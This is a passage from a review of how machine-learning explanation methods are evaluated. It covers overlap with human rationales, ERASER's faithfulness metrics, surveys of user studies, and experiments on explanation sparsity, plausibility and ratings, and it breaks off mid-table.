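Overlap measures agreement with people, so it can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose the model in the example ignored the 40 marked pixels and classified the image by its background. A correct map would highlight the background and score 0 on all three measures. A researcher choosing by overlap would prefer the map with an IoU of 0.6, even though it would be wrong. Nauta and colleagues make the same point about the husky, where a map of the snow would score badly against an outline of the animal.

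Zhang and colleagues interpreted two similar results differently. Their map for the label "father" mostly highlighted a child, which they took as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children. Their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, which they presented as a failure, noting that sinks and faucets often appear together. But a classifier trained on such pictures might well use faucets to recognise sinks, in which case the map was accurate. Highlighting the faucet is a mistake when locating objects, which was their main aim, but it may be the most useful part of the map for someone who wants to know how the classifier works.

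Overlap is much more informative when the researcher knows that the model uses the marked evidence. Nauta and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images of flowers in which only the colour of one area distinguished the classes. A model that classifies nearly all these images correctly must be using that area, so a correct map should highlight it. Tests that plant a cue in the training data rely on the same reasoning. With ordinary photographs, a correct prediction is weaker evidence that the model uses the marked area, since a classifier that detects snow will also be right about wolves standing in snow.

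*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) suggests another defence, that similarity to human reasons can be desirable, depending on the use, even when it departs from the network's actual reasoning. A doctor who asks a program what a clinical trial found may want to see the sentence that supports the answer, in order to check it. Overlap with sentences that other doctors marked is a sensible measure of how well the program finds such sentences, though it can't show why the program gave its answer.

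### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the passages that support the right answer. The tasks include judging whether film reviews are positive, checking claims against source texts and reading reports of clinical trials. For methods that select passages, ERASER reports token F1 and a more forgiving score that counts a selected passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5. For methods that score every token, it reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision and recall as the cut-off for selecting tokens is lowered. A higher AUPRC means that the tokens people marked tend to get higher scores than the rest.

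People don't fully agree on what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority or with existing marks, and found average F1 scores from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87, for checking claims. The marks also depend on the instructions. In e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If they chose neither, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. In several collections, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not all of it, so an explanation based on other good evidence loses points. DeYoung and colleagues had people mark some of the texts again more fully. *Disagreeing Rationales* keeps the annotators' disagreement and checks whether a model gives more weight to the words that more of them marked.

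ERASER measures faithfulness separately. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its prediction for text x, and r the tokens that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

As in Rathee and colleagues' test on graphs, a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table gives some of the results for two ways of explaining the same model, LIME and attention weights. Attention weights control how much each token contributes when the network combines information across a text.

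| Collection | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random order | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. Choosing the method that agreed better with people would therefore usually have meant choosing the less faithful one. The exceptions were e-SNLI and the claim-checking dataset, where LIME was better on both measures. The common-sense questions again show why a baseline matters, because ranking the words at random scored 0.594 for agreement, better than LIME. This is probably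 because the questions are short and people marked a large share of the words.

Researchers can also train a system to agree with people about which words matter. DeYoung and colleagues tested a system in which one network selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. On e-SNLI, training the first network on the words people had marked raised its agreement with them, measured by token F1, from 0.38 to 0.69, while the classification score rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

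In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether agreement with people's marks correlates with faithfulness across individual examples. They kept the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranked highest, altered the rest, and measured how well the model's prediction survived. They then did the same with 50 random selections of the same size and calculated the explanation's win rate, the share of random selections that it beat. For three language models and about 400 e-SNLI examples each, the correlation between win rate and IoU with people's marks was below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so a weaker relationship could exist.

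Part of the reason may be that the measure of faithfulness is itself unstable. For another model on the same data, attention's average win rate was 86% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens and 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. Such noise would hide a real correlation. Even so, these results don't support using overlap as a stand-in for faithfulness.

### What papers do

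Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method and appeared at one of twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% relied only on anecdotal evidence, 58% used some quantitative measure, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about one paper in twenty had a user study with experts. The share of papers relying only on anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

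The review sorts quantitative measures by twelve properties of a good explanation, two of which match the questions in Kim and Doshi-Velez's tutorial. Compactness is the size of the explanation, which matters because people can take in only a limited amount of information. Coherence is how well the explanation fits prior knowledge and beliefs, or its "reasonableness to users". Nauta and colleagues list about 40 papers that used automated tests to measure size and about 60 that used them to compare explanations with what people would expect. They also count agreement with established explanation methods as coherence, so a new method scores lower when it corrects an old method's mistake.

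More recent surveys found fewer user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of the papers they surveyed from three machine-learning conferences, and in about 19% from a computer-vision conference and 20% from a language-processing conference in 2025. The conferences and selection rules differ from those in Nauta and colleagues' review, so the lower figures don't show that practice has got worse. Moshkovitz and colleagues also checked only 25 of their language model's answers by hand, and agreed with 88% of them.

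Suh and colleagues report a far lower figure. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained phrases suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. They read those 253 and judged that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested explanations on people.

This figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" or described its participants as doctors. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But the total also includes papers that may never have claimed to help a user, such as those using explanations for scientific discovery,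 and they acknowledge that these may not need such a test. A more secure finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts mentioned human evaluation did not include any. Many of these papers treated their explanations as obviously understandable because they were concise or in plain language.

The number of user studies is also a poor measure of their quality. Of the 128 papers with human evidence, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

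The categories in these surveys also don't separate reasonableness from other qualities. A printed heat map counts as anecdotal evidence, an overlap score as a quantitative measure and a set of ratings as a user study, but all three may measure only how reasonable the explanations look. Of the papers with user studies that Nauta and colleagues list, 27 asked for ratings and 12 for comparisons, while 24 asked people to predict the model's output. Suh and colleagues do not count comparison with human annotations as human evidence, so a paper that reports only an overlap score would count as having a quantitative evaluation in Nauta and colleagues' survey but as lacking human evidence in theirs.

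People who use explanation methods also rely on reasonableness to judge whether explanations are correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge and four had run a user study. Five had not checked the explanations, but assumed they were correct because they looked as expected.

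## Experiments on whether fewer features help people

Doshi-Velez and Kim said sparsity should be used as a proxy only after someone had tested on people whether it is worth having. Several teams have run such tests. In the largest test, researchers varied the number of features in a model that predicts apartment prices. Other teams varied the length of written rules, or the number of changes in statements such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more".

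### Pricing apartments with a model's help

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The screen always listed the same eight facts about each apartment: its square footage, its maintenance fee, how long it had been for sale, how far it was from the subway and from a school, and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and rooms in total it had.

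The model was a weighted sum, and the researchers varied its presentation in two ways. Some participants had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, and others had one that used all eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. This gave four groups. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients had this formula in front of them:

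price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. The researchers chose ordinary test apartments for which both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. For one apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the two-feature model predicted $1,015,000 and the eight-feature model predicted $957,560, so all four groups saw $1 million. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the presentation, not the quality of the predictions.

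In the first two studies, participants guessed what the model would predict for each test apartment, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess of it and u the participant's own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|

A low simulation error means that the person can predict the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. A low deviation means that the person follows the model, which was usually wise because its predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' own estimates. The third outcome was whether people corrected the model when it made a large mistake. In those cases, a high deviation is better.

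In the first and second studies, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. This strongly supports sparsity and fits Lipton's argument that a person can carry out a short calculation. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who had eight features and no visible coefficients. The first study had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these two groups, so it could have missed a smaller one.

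In the first study, participants with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence that its predictions were right, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not rely on it more. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second study.

### Correcting a large mistake

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. To exploit this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000, and participants in all four groups saw a prediction of $1.5 million. In the first two studies, people who could see the coefficients gave price estimates closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't.

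Having a model could make people's price estimates less accurate. One apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but both models predicted more than $1 million. A comparison group that priced the apartments without a model came closer to this one's sale price than the groups that had a model.

| Study | Participants | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
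|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, to match US medians | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third study also measured how far people moved towards the model. If u₁ is a person's first estimate and u₂ the estimate after seeing the model's prediction, then

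weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model did not differ significantly on this measure either. In this study, seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. In the first two studies, participants gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the formula would have guessed a high number for the apartment with three bathrooms, and seeing that number may have raised their own estimate. The coefficients may also have distracted people from the apartment. In the third study, participants had already looked at each apartment without any model, so they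 had a better chance to notice the odd layout.

The fourth study removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients still did worse, so guessing can't fully explain the difference. Among people who saw the message, the difference disappeared for the apartment from the earlier studies. A difference remained for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, but it was not significant.

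The researchers attribute the harm to information overload. That may be too strong a term for a formula with two coefficients and one fixed adjustment. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people busy with a formula look less carefully at the case in front of them.

### Separating the number of features from their visibility

The harm in the first two studies came from showing the coefficients. Whether it matters if there are two or eight of them is a separate question, so these results are not evidence against sparse explanations.

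Showing people the formula helped them predict the model when the formula was short and seems to have hurt when it was long. The group that saw two coefficients had the lowest simulation error, the group that saw eight had the highest, and the groups that saw none fell in between. In the first two studies, the group that saw eight coefficients also departed most from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments and gave the least accurate estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both studies. Designers who show people a model's workings therefore have a good reason to keep them short.

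For following the model on ordinary apartments, the number of features made no significant difference in any of the three studies that varied it.

The evidence on correcting mistakes is less clear. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the number of features had no significant effect in the first study (p = 0.29), a borderline one in the second (p = 0.045) and a clear one in the third (p = 0.001). The published tests don't show which groups did better, so it remains unclear whether a sparser model makes people better or worse at catching its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged that the number of features had no strong effect on detecting mistakes, and left the eight-feature model out of the fourth study.

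The two models may also have differed in how reasonable they looked. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too simple. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to offset the overlap with bedrooms, which could have looked like a mistake. Either impression could have hidden an effect of sparsity on how closely people followed the model.

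A pilot for the third study suggests another benefit of a short formula. People who had seen it on earlier apartments began to give estimates closer to the model's prediction before they saw that prediction. The researchers suspect they had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and were applying them on their own.

### Reading rules about aliens

A set of rules can vary in several kinds of complexity, unlike a price formula, which can vary in only one. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had produced them. The rules described which foods an alien would like in which circumstances, or which medicines it needed for which symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants saw the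 circumstances, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation fitted the rules.

The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's conclusion, and the number of times a condition appeared. They also varied the number of new cognitive chunks. For example, the rules might define "windy" as meaning that the alien was coughing or checking the news, and use "windy" in later lines. In half of these questions they gave the chunk a name, and in the other half they wrote out its full definition wherever it applied.

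*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, by Isaac Lage and colleagues, added two tasks to the design. People chose a recommendation themselves (forward simulation), and they judged whether the answer would change if one of the circumstances changed. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers in both studies.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan: food | Narayanan: medicine | Lage: food | Lage: medicine |
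|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new chunk | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Writing chunks out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

In the later study, new chunks added around 20 seconds over the range tested, and greater length added around 10. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule-based models have worked to reduce overlap between rules, and suggest focusing instead on length and how new concepts are introduced.

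The ranking of chunks above length is less secure than the later study suggests. By these estimates, going from two lines to ten in the earlier study added 26 to 30 seconds, while going from one chunk to five added 18 to 34. Length therefore added about as much time as new chunks, and more in the medical version. An extra line added much less time in the later study, perhaps partly because that study mixed three tasks. In both studies, each additional chunk added more time than each additional line, so counting them equally will give a misleading measure of how hard the rules are to read.

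The researchers had expected names to save time, so the last row of the table surprised them. A name shortens the rules, but the reader has to look up its definition in one line and apply it in another. Familiar chunks may still save effort, but these participants had to learn that "windy" meant coughing or checking the news, and then used the word only a few times. Shortening an explanation with terms that are new to the reader can make it slower to read.

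Neither study found much effect on accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues found that longer rules led to slightly more errors, and that in the medical version more chunks led to slightly fewer. They suggest that some kinds of difficulty may force people to think more carefully. Lage and colleagues found that no change to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

The design made it hard to detect an effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could stay accurate on harder rules by taking longer. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited for the later study. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy fell sharply. A nurse with only ten seconds might therefore make mistakes on a rule that just slowed these participants down.

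The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the later study's experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer when asked whether a change in circumstances would alter the answer than when asked for a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds. To judge how hard a set of rules will be to use, a researcher needs to know what the reader has to do with it as well as how many lines it has.

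Participants also rated longer rules and rules with more new chunks as harder to use. These ratings may partly reflect pay, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner. In other studies, people found longer rules more convincing.

The form of a model can matter as well as its size. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment on credit scoring by Huysmans and co-authors, in which people preferred decision tables to other kinds of classifier and used them more accurately. They also cite a 1992 experiment in which people preferred decision trees to tables. A tree and a table can express the same rules with the same features, so the number of features can't explain a preference for either.

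### How many changes people want in a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank might tell an applicant that an income $1,000 higher would have secured the loan. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the usual measure of sparsity is

S(x, x′) = the number of features i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

Methods for producing counterfactuals commonly try to keep the number of changed features low. *FCx* (2026) does so on the grounds that fewer changes make the explanation easier for the user to interpret.

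*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users. Few papers gave a specific number of feature changes, and those that did ranged from one or two to between eight and thirty. Several experiments had shown that counterfactuals help people, but the explanations they used changed only one feature, so the experiments couldn't show whether one change was better than three.

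The first direct tests that Keane and colleagues found came from a group at the University of Ulm, which varied the typical number of changes over a series of studies. People rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. However, the group was comparing methods, which may also have differed in which features they changed. *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), one of the group's studies, asked 164 people to evaluate explanations and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive.

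Another experiment from Ulm suggests why the smallest change may not be the best. *Capturing Users’ Reality*, by Förster, Hühn and colleagues, explains a neural network that sorts German houses into price ranges. Their method looks for an alternative house that is similar to the original and also resembles real houses. In one example, the network put a house in the €200,000 to €350,000 range. The alternative, in the €600,000 to €800,000 range, was slightly larger, had underfloor heating and two more parking spaces, and was well kept, whereas the original needed renovation. A house that differed only in its parking would be a sparser alternative, but few buyers would believe that parking explained the price difference.

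Their method changed a median of six features, compared with three for a method that aimed only for small and sparse changes. On a scale from 0 to 3, the 46 students in the study rated the realism of the new method's houses at 1.78, compared with 1.50 for the other method's houses and 1.70 for real houses. When the students compared explanations of the same house, they said in 63% of pairs that the new method's alternative differed in too many ways, and also in 63% of pairs that it better explained the difference in price. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

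The new method changed more features and also chose more realistic combinations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of changes. But it does show that people can notice that an explanation is less sparse and still find it more suitable. Explanations with about six changes also did better here than those with about three, so two or three changes seem less likely to be the best number in general.

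Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The explanations concerned whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. Across all 85, the number of changed features had almost no correlation with the average rating (below 0.1 in absolute value).

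The results differed between topics. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues report that people preferred fewer changes, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.64 for sparsity and several related measures. They found no such preference for obesity, where people seemed to favour more comprehensive explanations, and no consistent pattern for heart disease. With at most 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more.

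Even the mushroom result is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number meant approval. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that people approved more of explanations with more changes. The correlation across all 85 explanations is near zero whether or not the scores were reversed.

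Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict people's ratings from combinations of seven automated measures, including sparsity, closeness to the original input and closeness to real data. Most of the resulting models did worse than guessing the average rating. They give the most detail on satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best combination explained about a third of the variation. Adding more than three or four measures made the predictions worse.

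Such relationships are weak partly because a count treats all changes as equal. An applicant may find it easy to ask for a smaller loan and almost impossible to change jobs, but each adds one to the count. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the usual measures did not match users' preferences. The researchers then interviewed 43 people over two sessions and used their choices between pairs of counterfactuals to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature.

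The kind of feature also affects how well people understand a change. *Features of Explainability* (2022) found that participants were less accurate about continuous quantities, such as weight and duration, than about some other features. It suggests that people may be able to keep track of at least four categories of a feature. Two changes to yes-or-no features could therefore be easier to follow than one change to a continuous quantity, although the single change is sparser.

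### Exact explanations and inexperienced readers

By Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, these experiments validate sparsity for some purposes. There is good evidence for showing people two coefficients instead of eight when they need to predict a weighted sum. There is also good evidence for giving field workers shorter rules with fewer new concepts, which are quicker to apply by hand. The apartment experiments do not show that sparsity helps people make better decisions with a model, and the ratings of counterfactuals do not support making as few changes as possible.

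The explanations in these experiments were also exact. The price formula on the screen was the model itself, and the alien rules fully determined the right answer, so participants who followed them correctly could not be misled about how the system worked. A LIME list of five features leaves out part of what a large neural network does, so people might find the list easy to use and still predict the network badly. We therefore can't assume that the advantage of short explanations in these experiments extends to short explanations of complicated models.

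Most participants were members of the public doing short tasks for a few dollars. An estate agent might notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without being warned, or might think of eight coefficients as two or three familiar groups. Someone who used the same model every day could learn all eight. The alien experiments deliberately removed prior knowledge, which makes the comparison between rules cleaner but means they can't test these possibilities. Trials with clinicians address some of them.

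The apartment experiments also gave participants little reason to look for faults in the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did look for faults, because they needed apartments that the model would price badly. They read the coefficients and saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. An auditor would use an explanation in the same way. To test whether sparsity helps people find faults, a researcher could give them a formula with two or eight features and ask them to describe the apartments it would price badly.

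## Experiments on explanations that people find convincing

The experiments on apartment prices and alien diets measured what people could do with an explanation. Other researchers have studied which explanations people find convincing. The evidence does not support counting features instead of running a survey, which would work only if people usually preferred sparse explanations. It also does not support replacing a test of performance with a survey, since that would require convincing explanations to usually help people.

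### Short rules against long ones

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested whether people find short rules more plausible than long ones. They call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which is higher when people make fewer mistakes applying the model by hand. For example, a model that always predicts the most common class is very easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

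The rules came from four datasets, covering traffic accidents by country, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Software learned pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to similar numbers of cases. For mushrooms, one search method found that a foul smell means a mushroom is poisonous. This rule covers 2,160 mushrooms, all poisonous. Another method found a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous. The two rules are almost equal in coverage and accuracy, so a program that also favored fewer conditions would choose the rule about smell.

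Across five experiments, 390 crowd workers made 2,958 judgements. In the first experiment, participants read dictionary definitions of "plausible", then chose the more plausible rule in each pair and said whether their preference was strong or weak. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how these preferences correlated with the difference in length between the two rules. A positive value means that people preferred longer rules.

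| Dataset | Rule pairs | Judgements | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People did not prefer short rules in any of the four datasets, and they somewhat preferred long ones for cities and mushrooms. The mushroom result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treated all 250 judgements as independent even though they covered only ten pairs of rules. Peculiarities of a few pairs could have produced the correlation.

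### Why a longer rule can look better

Fürnkranz and colleagues first considered the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1983. Tversky and Kahneman's participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and then said whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description more convincing because it fits Linda, even though it also makes the description less probable.

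The comparison with rules is loose. An extra condition in the "if" part of a rule can make the rule more accurate, so preferring the longer rule is not necessarily a mistake.

People may also misread "and". In the sentence "He invited friends and colleagues", the word adds one group to another, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases. A second experiment added quiz questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. Workers had to notice the contradiction to answer correctly, and those who failed the quiz could not take part. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03, but for mushrooms τ fell only from 0.37 to 0.28.

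The harder quiz also changed who took part. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed were probably more careful in general, so the misreading of "and" may explain only part of the drop.

Another possible cause is that one condition that seems relevant can make a whole rule seem plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues had workers rate how relevant each mushroom property seemed. The rating of a rule's most relevant property correlated with the rule's plausibility (τ = 0.27), whereas the average rating of its properties had a slight negative correlation (−0.11). A longer rule is more likely to include a property that seems highly relevant. It is also more likely to include a name people recognise, but the researchers found no significant effect of recognition, which they estimated from how central each condition's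 Wikipedia page was in the network of links.

Workers also misjudged statistical evidence. When the researchers showed how often each film rule was right, workers favoured rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24) but ignored how many films that rate was based on. In one pair, the short rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and the long rule for 29 of 55, or 53%. A one-point difference means almost nothing with only 55 films. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so showing success rates could make them look better than they are.

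The researchers chose topics that workers could understand but not check, which suits a study of first impressions. None of the judges were experts, though, and a mushroom specialist might well prefer the rule about smell.

### Readers who know the subject

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of decision trees and rule lists. The students found larger models more understandable on a dataset about labour contracts, but preferred smaller ones on a dataset about prescribing contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the students knew more about employment, so additional steps helped them follow the decision. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of knowledge.

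Evidence from doctors gives some support to this interpretation. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected decision tree rules they found too short, and preferred explanations that gave every attribute a weight and sorted the attributes into those for and against the diagnosis. This is what Doshi-Velez and Kim would expect of specialists, who may want an explanation to include facts they already know.

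Recent studies also find that preferences vary between scenarios and between people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations of a software agent's action with contrastive ones, which explain only why the agent did one thing and not another. Its 104 participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants liked complete explanations because they gave the big picture, while others liked contrastive ones because they were clear and brief. Participants also favoured explanations that were easy to accept given what they already believed.

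### Ratings and predictions

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether highly rated explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The networks in one task classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and those in the other predicted from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.

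The study compared five methods. LIME listed five weighted features. Anchor gave a short rule under which the model would very probably produce the same output. The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output changed. The prototype method, which has its own network, showed the most similar stored example and the features behind the match. A composite explanation combined the other four.

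In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs so that people could not succeed just by solving the task themselves.

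Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 in answer to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table gives the average ratings and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over both tests.

| Method | Reviews: change in accuracy | Reviews: rating | Census: change in accuracy | Census: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
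| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's improvement on census data was statistically significant, and it could have been anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the same material twice, since no group repeated the test without explanations. The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on both datasets but made almost no difference to accuracy on census data. People may have liked having more information without being able to use it.

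Hase and Bansal also checked whether ratings predicted correctness on individual answers in the counterfactual test, and found no evidence that they did. For reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For census data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They add that they have not shown ratings and correctness to be unrelated. The data do not rule out a gain of five points for each step, which would be substantial on a seven-point scale.

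One of their examples shows how a very sparse explanation can fail. The model had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor's explanation was a rule containing only the word "bittersweet". Participants then predicted the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words had changed too. The rule didn't help them, because it applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet". Of the 13 answers given with explanations of any kind, 7 were correct, about what guessing would give.

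*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found a clearer gap between opinion and performance. It asked people to identify the goal of a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. Users rated two of the explanation methods similarly but were about 20 percentage points more accurate with one than with the other. More confident answers were more often right with the better method but more often wrong with the worse one, where a designer who took confidence as a sign of understanding would have been misled.

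*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nevertheless cites an established positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people find an explanation. It then trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs in place of people. Hase and Bansal did not find support for that correlation, although they asked people whether explanations showed the model's reasons, not whether they were useful. A language model used as the predictor can also bypass the explanation, a problem described in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

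### Judging the fat in a meal

Predicting a model's output is a simplified task, because doctors and loan officers normally use a model to make their own decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two tasks using the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients.

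In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and most of them had the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds: prototypes, which were four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and features, which were a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

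| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
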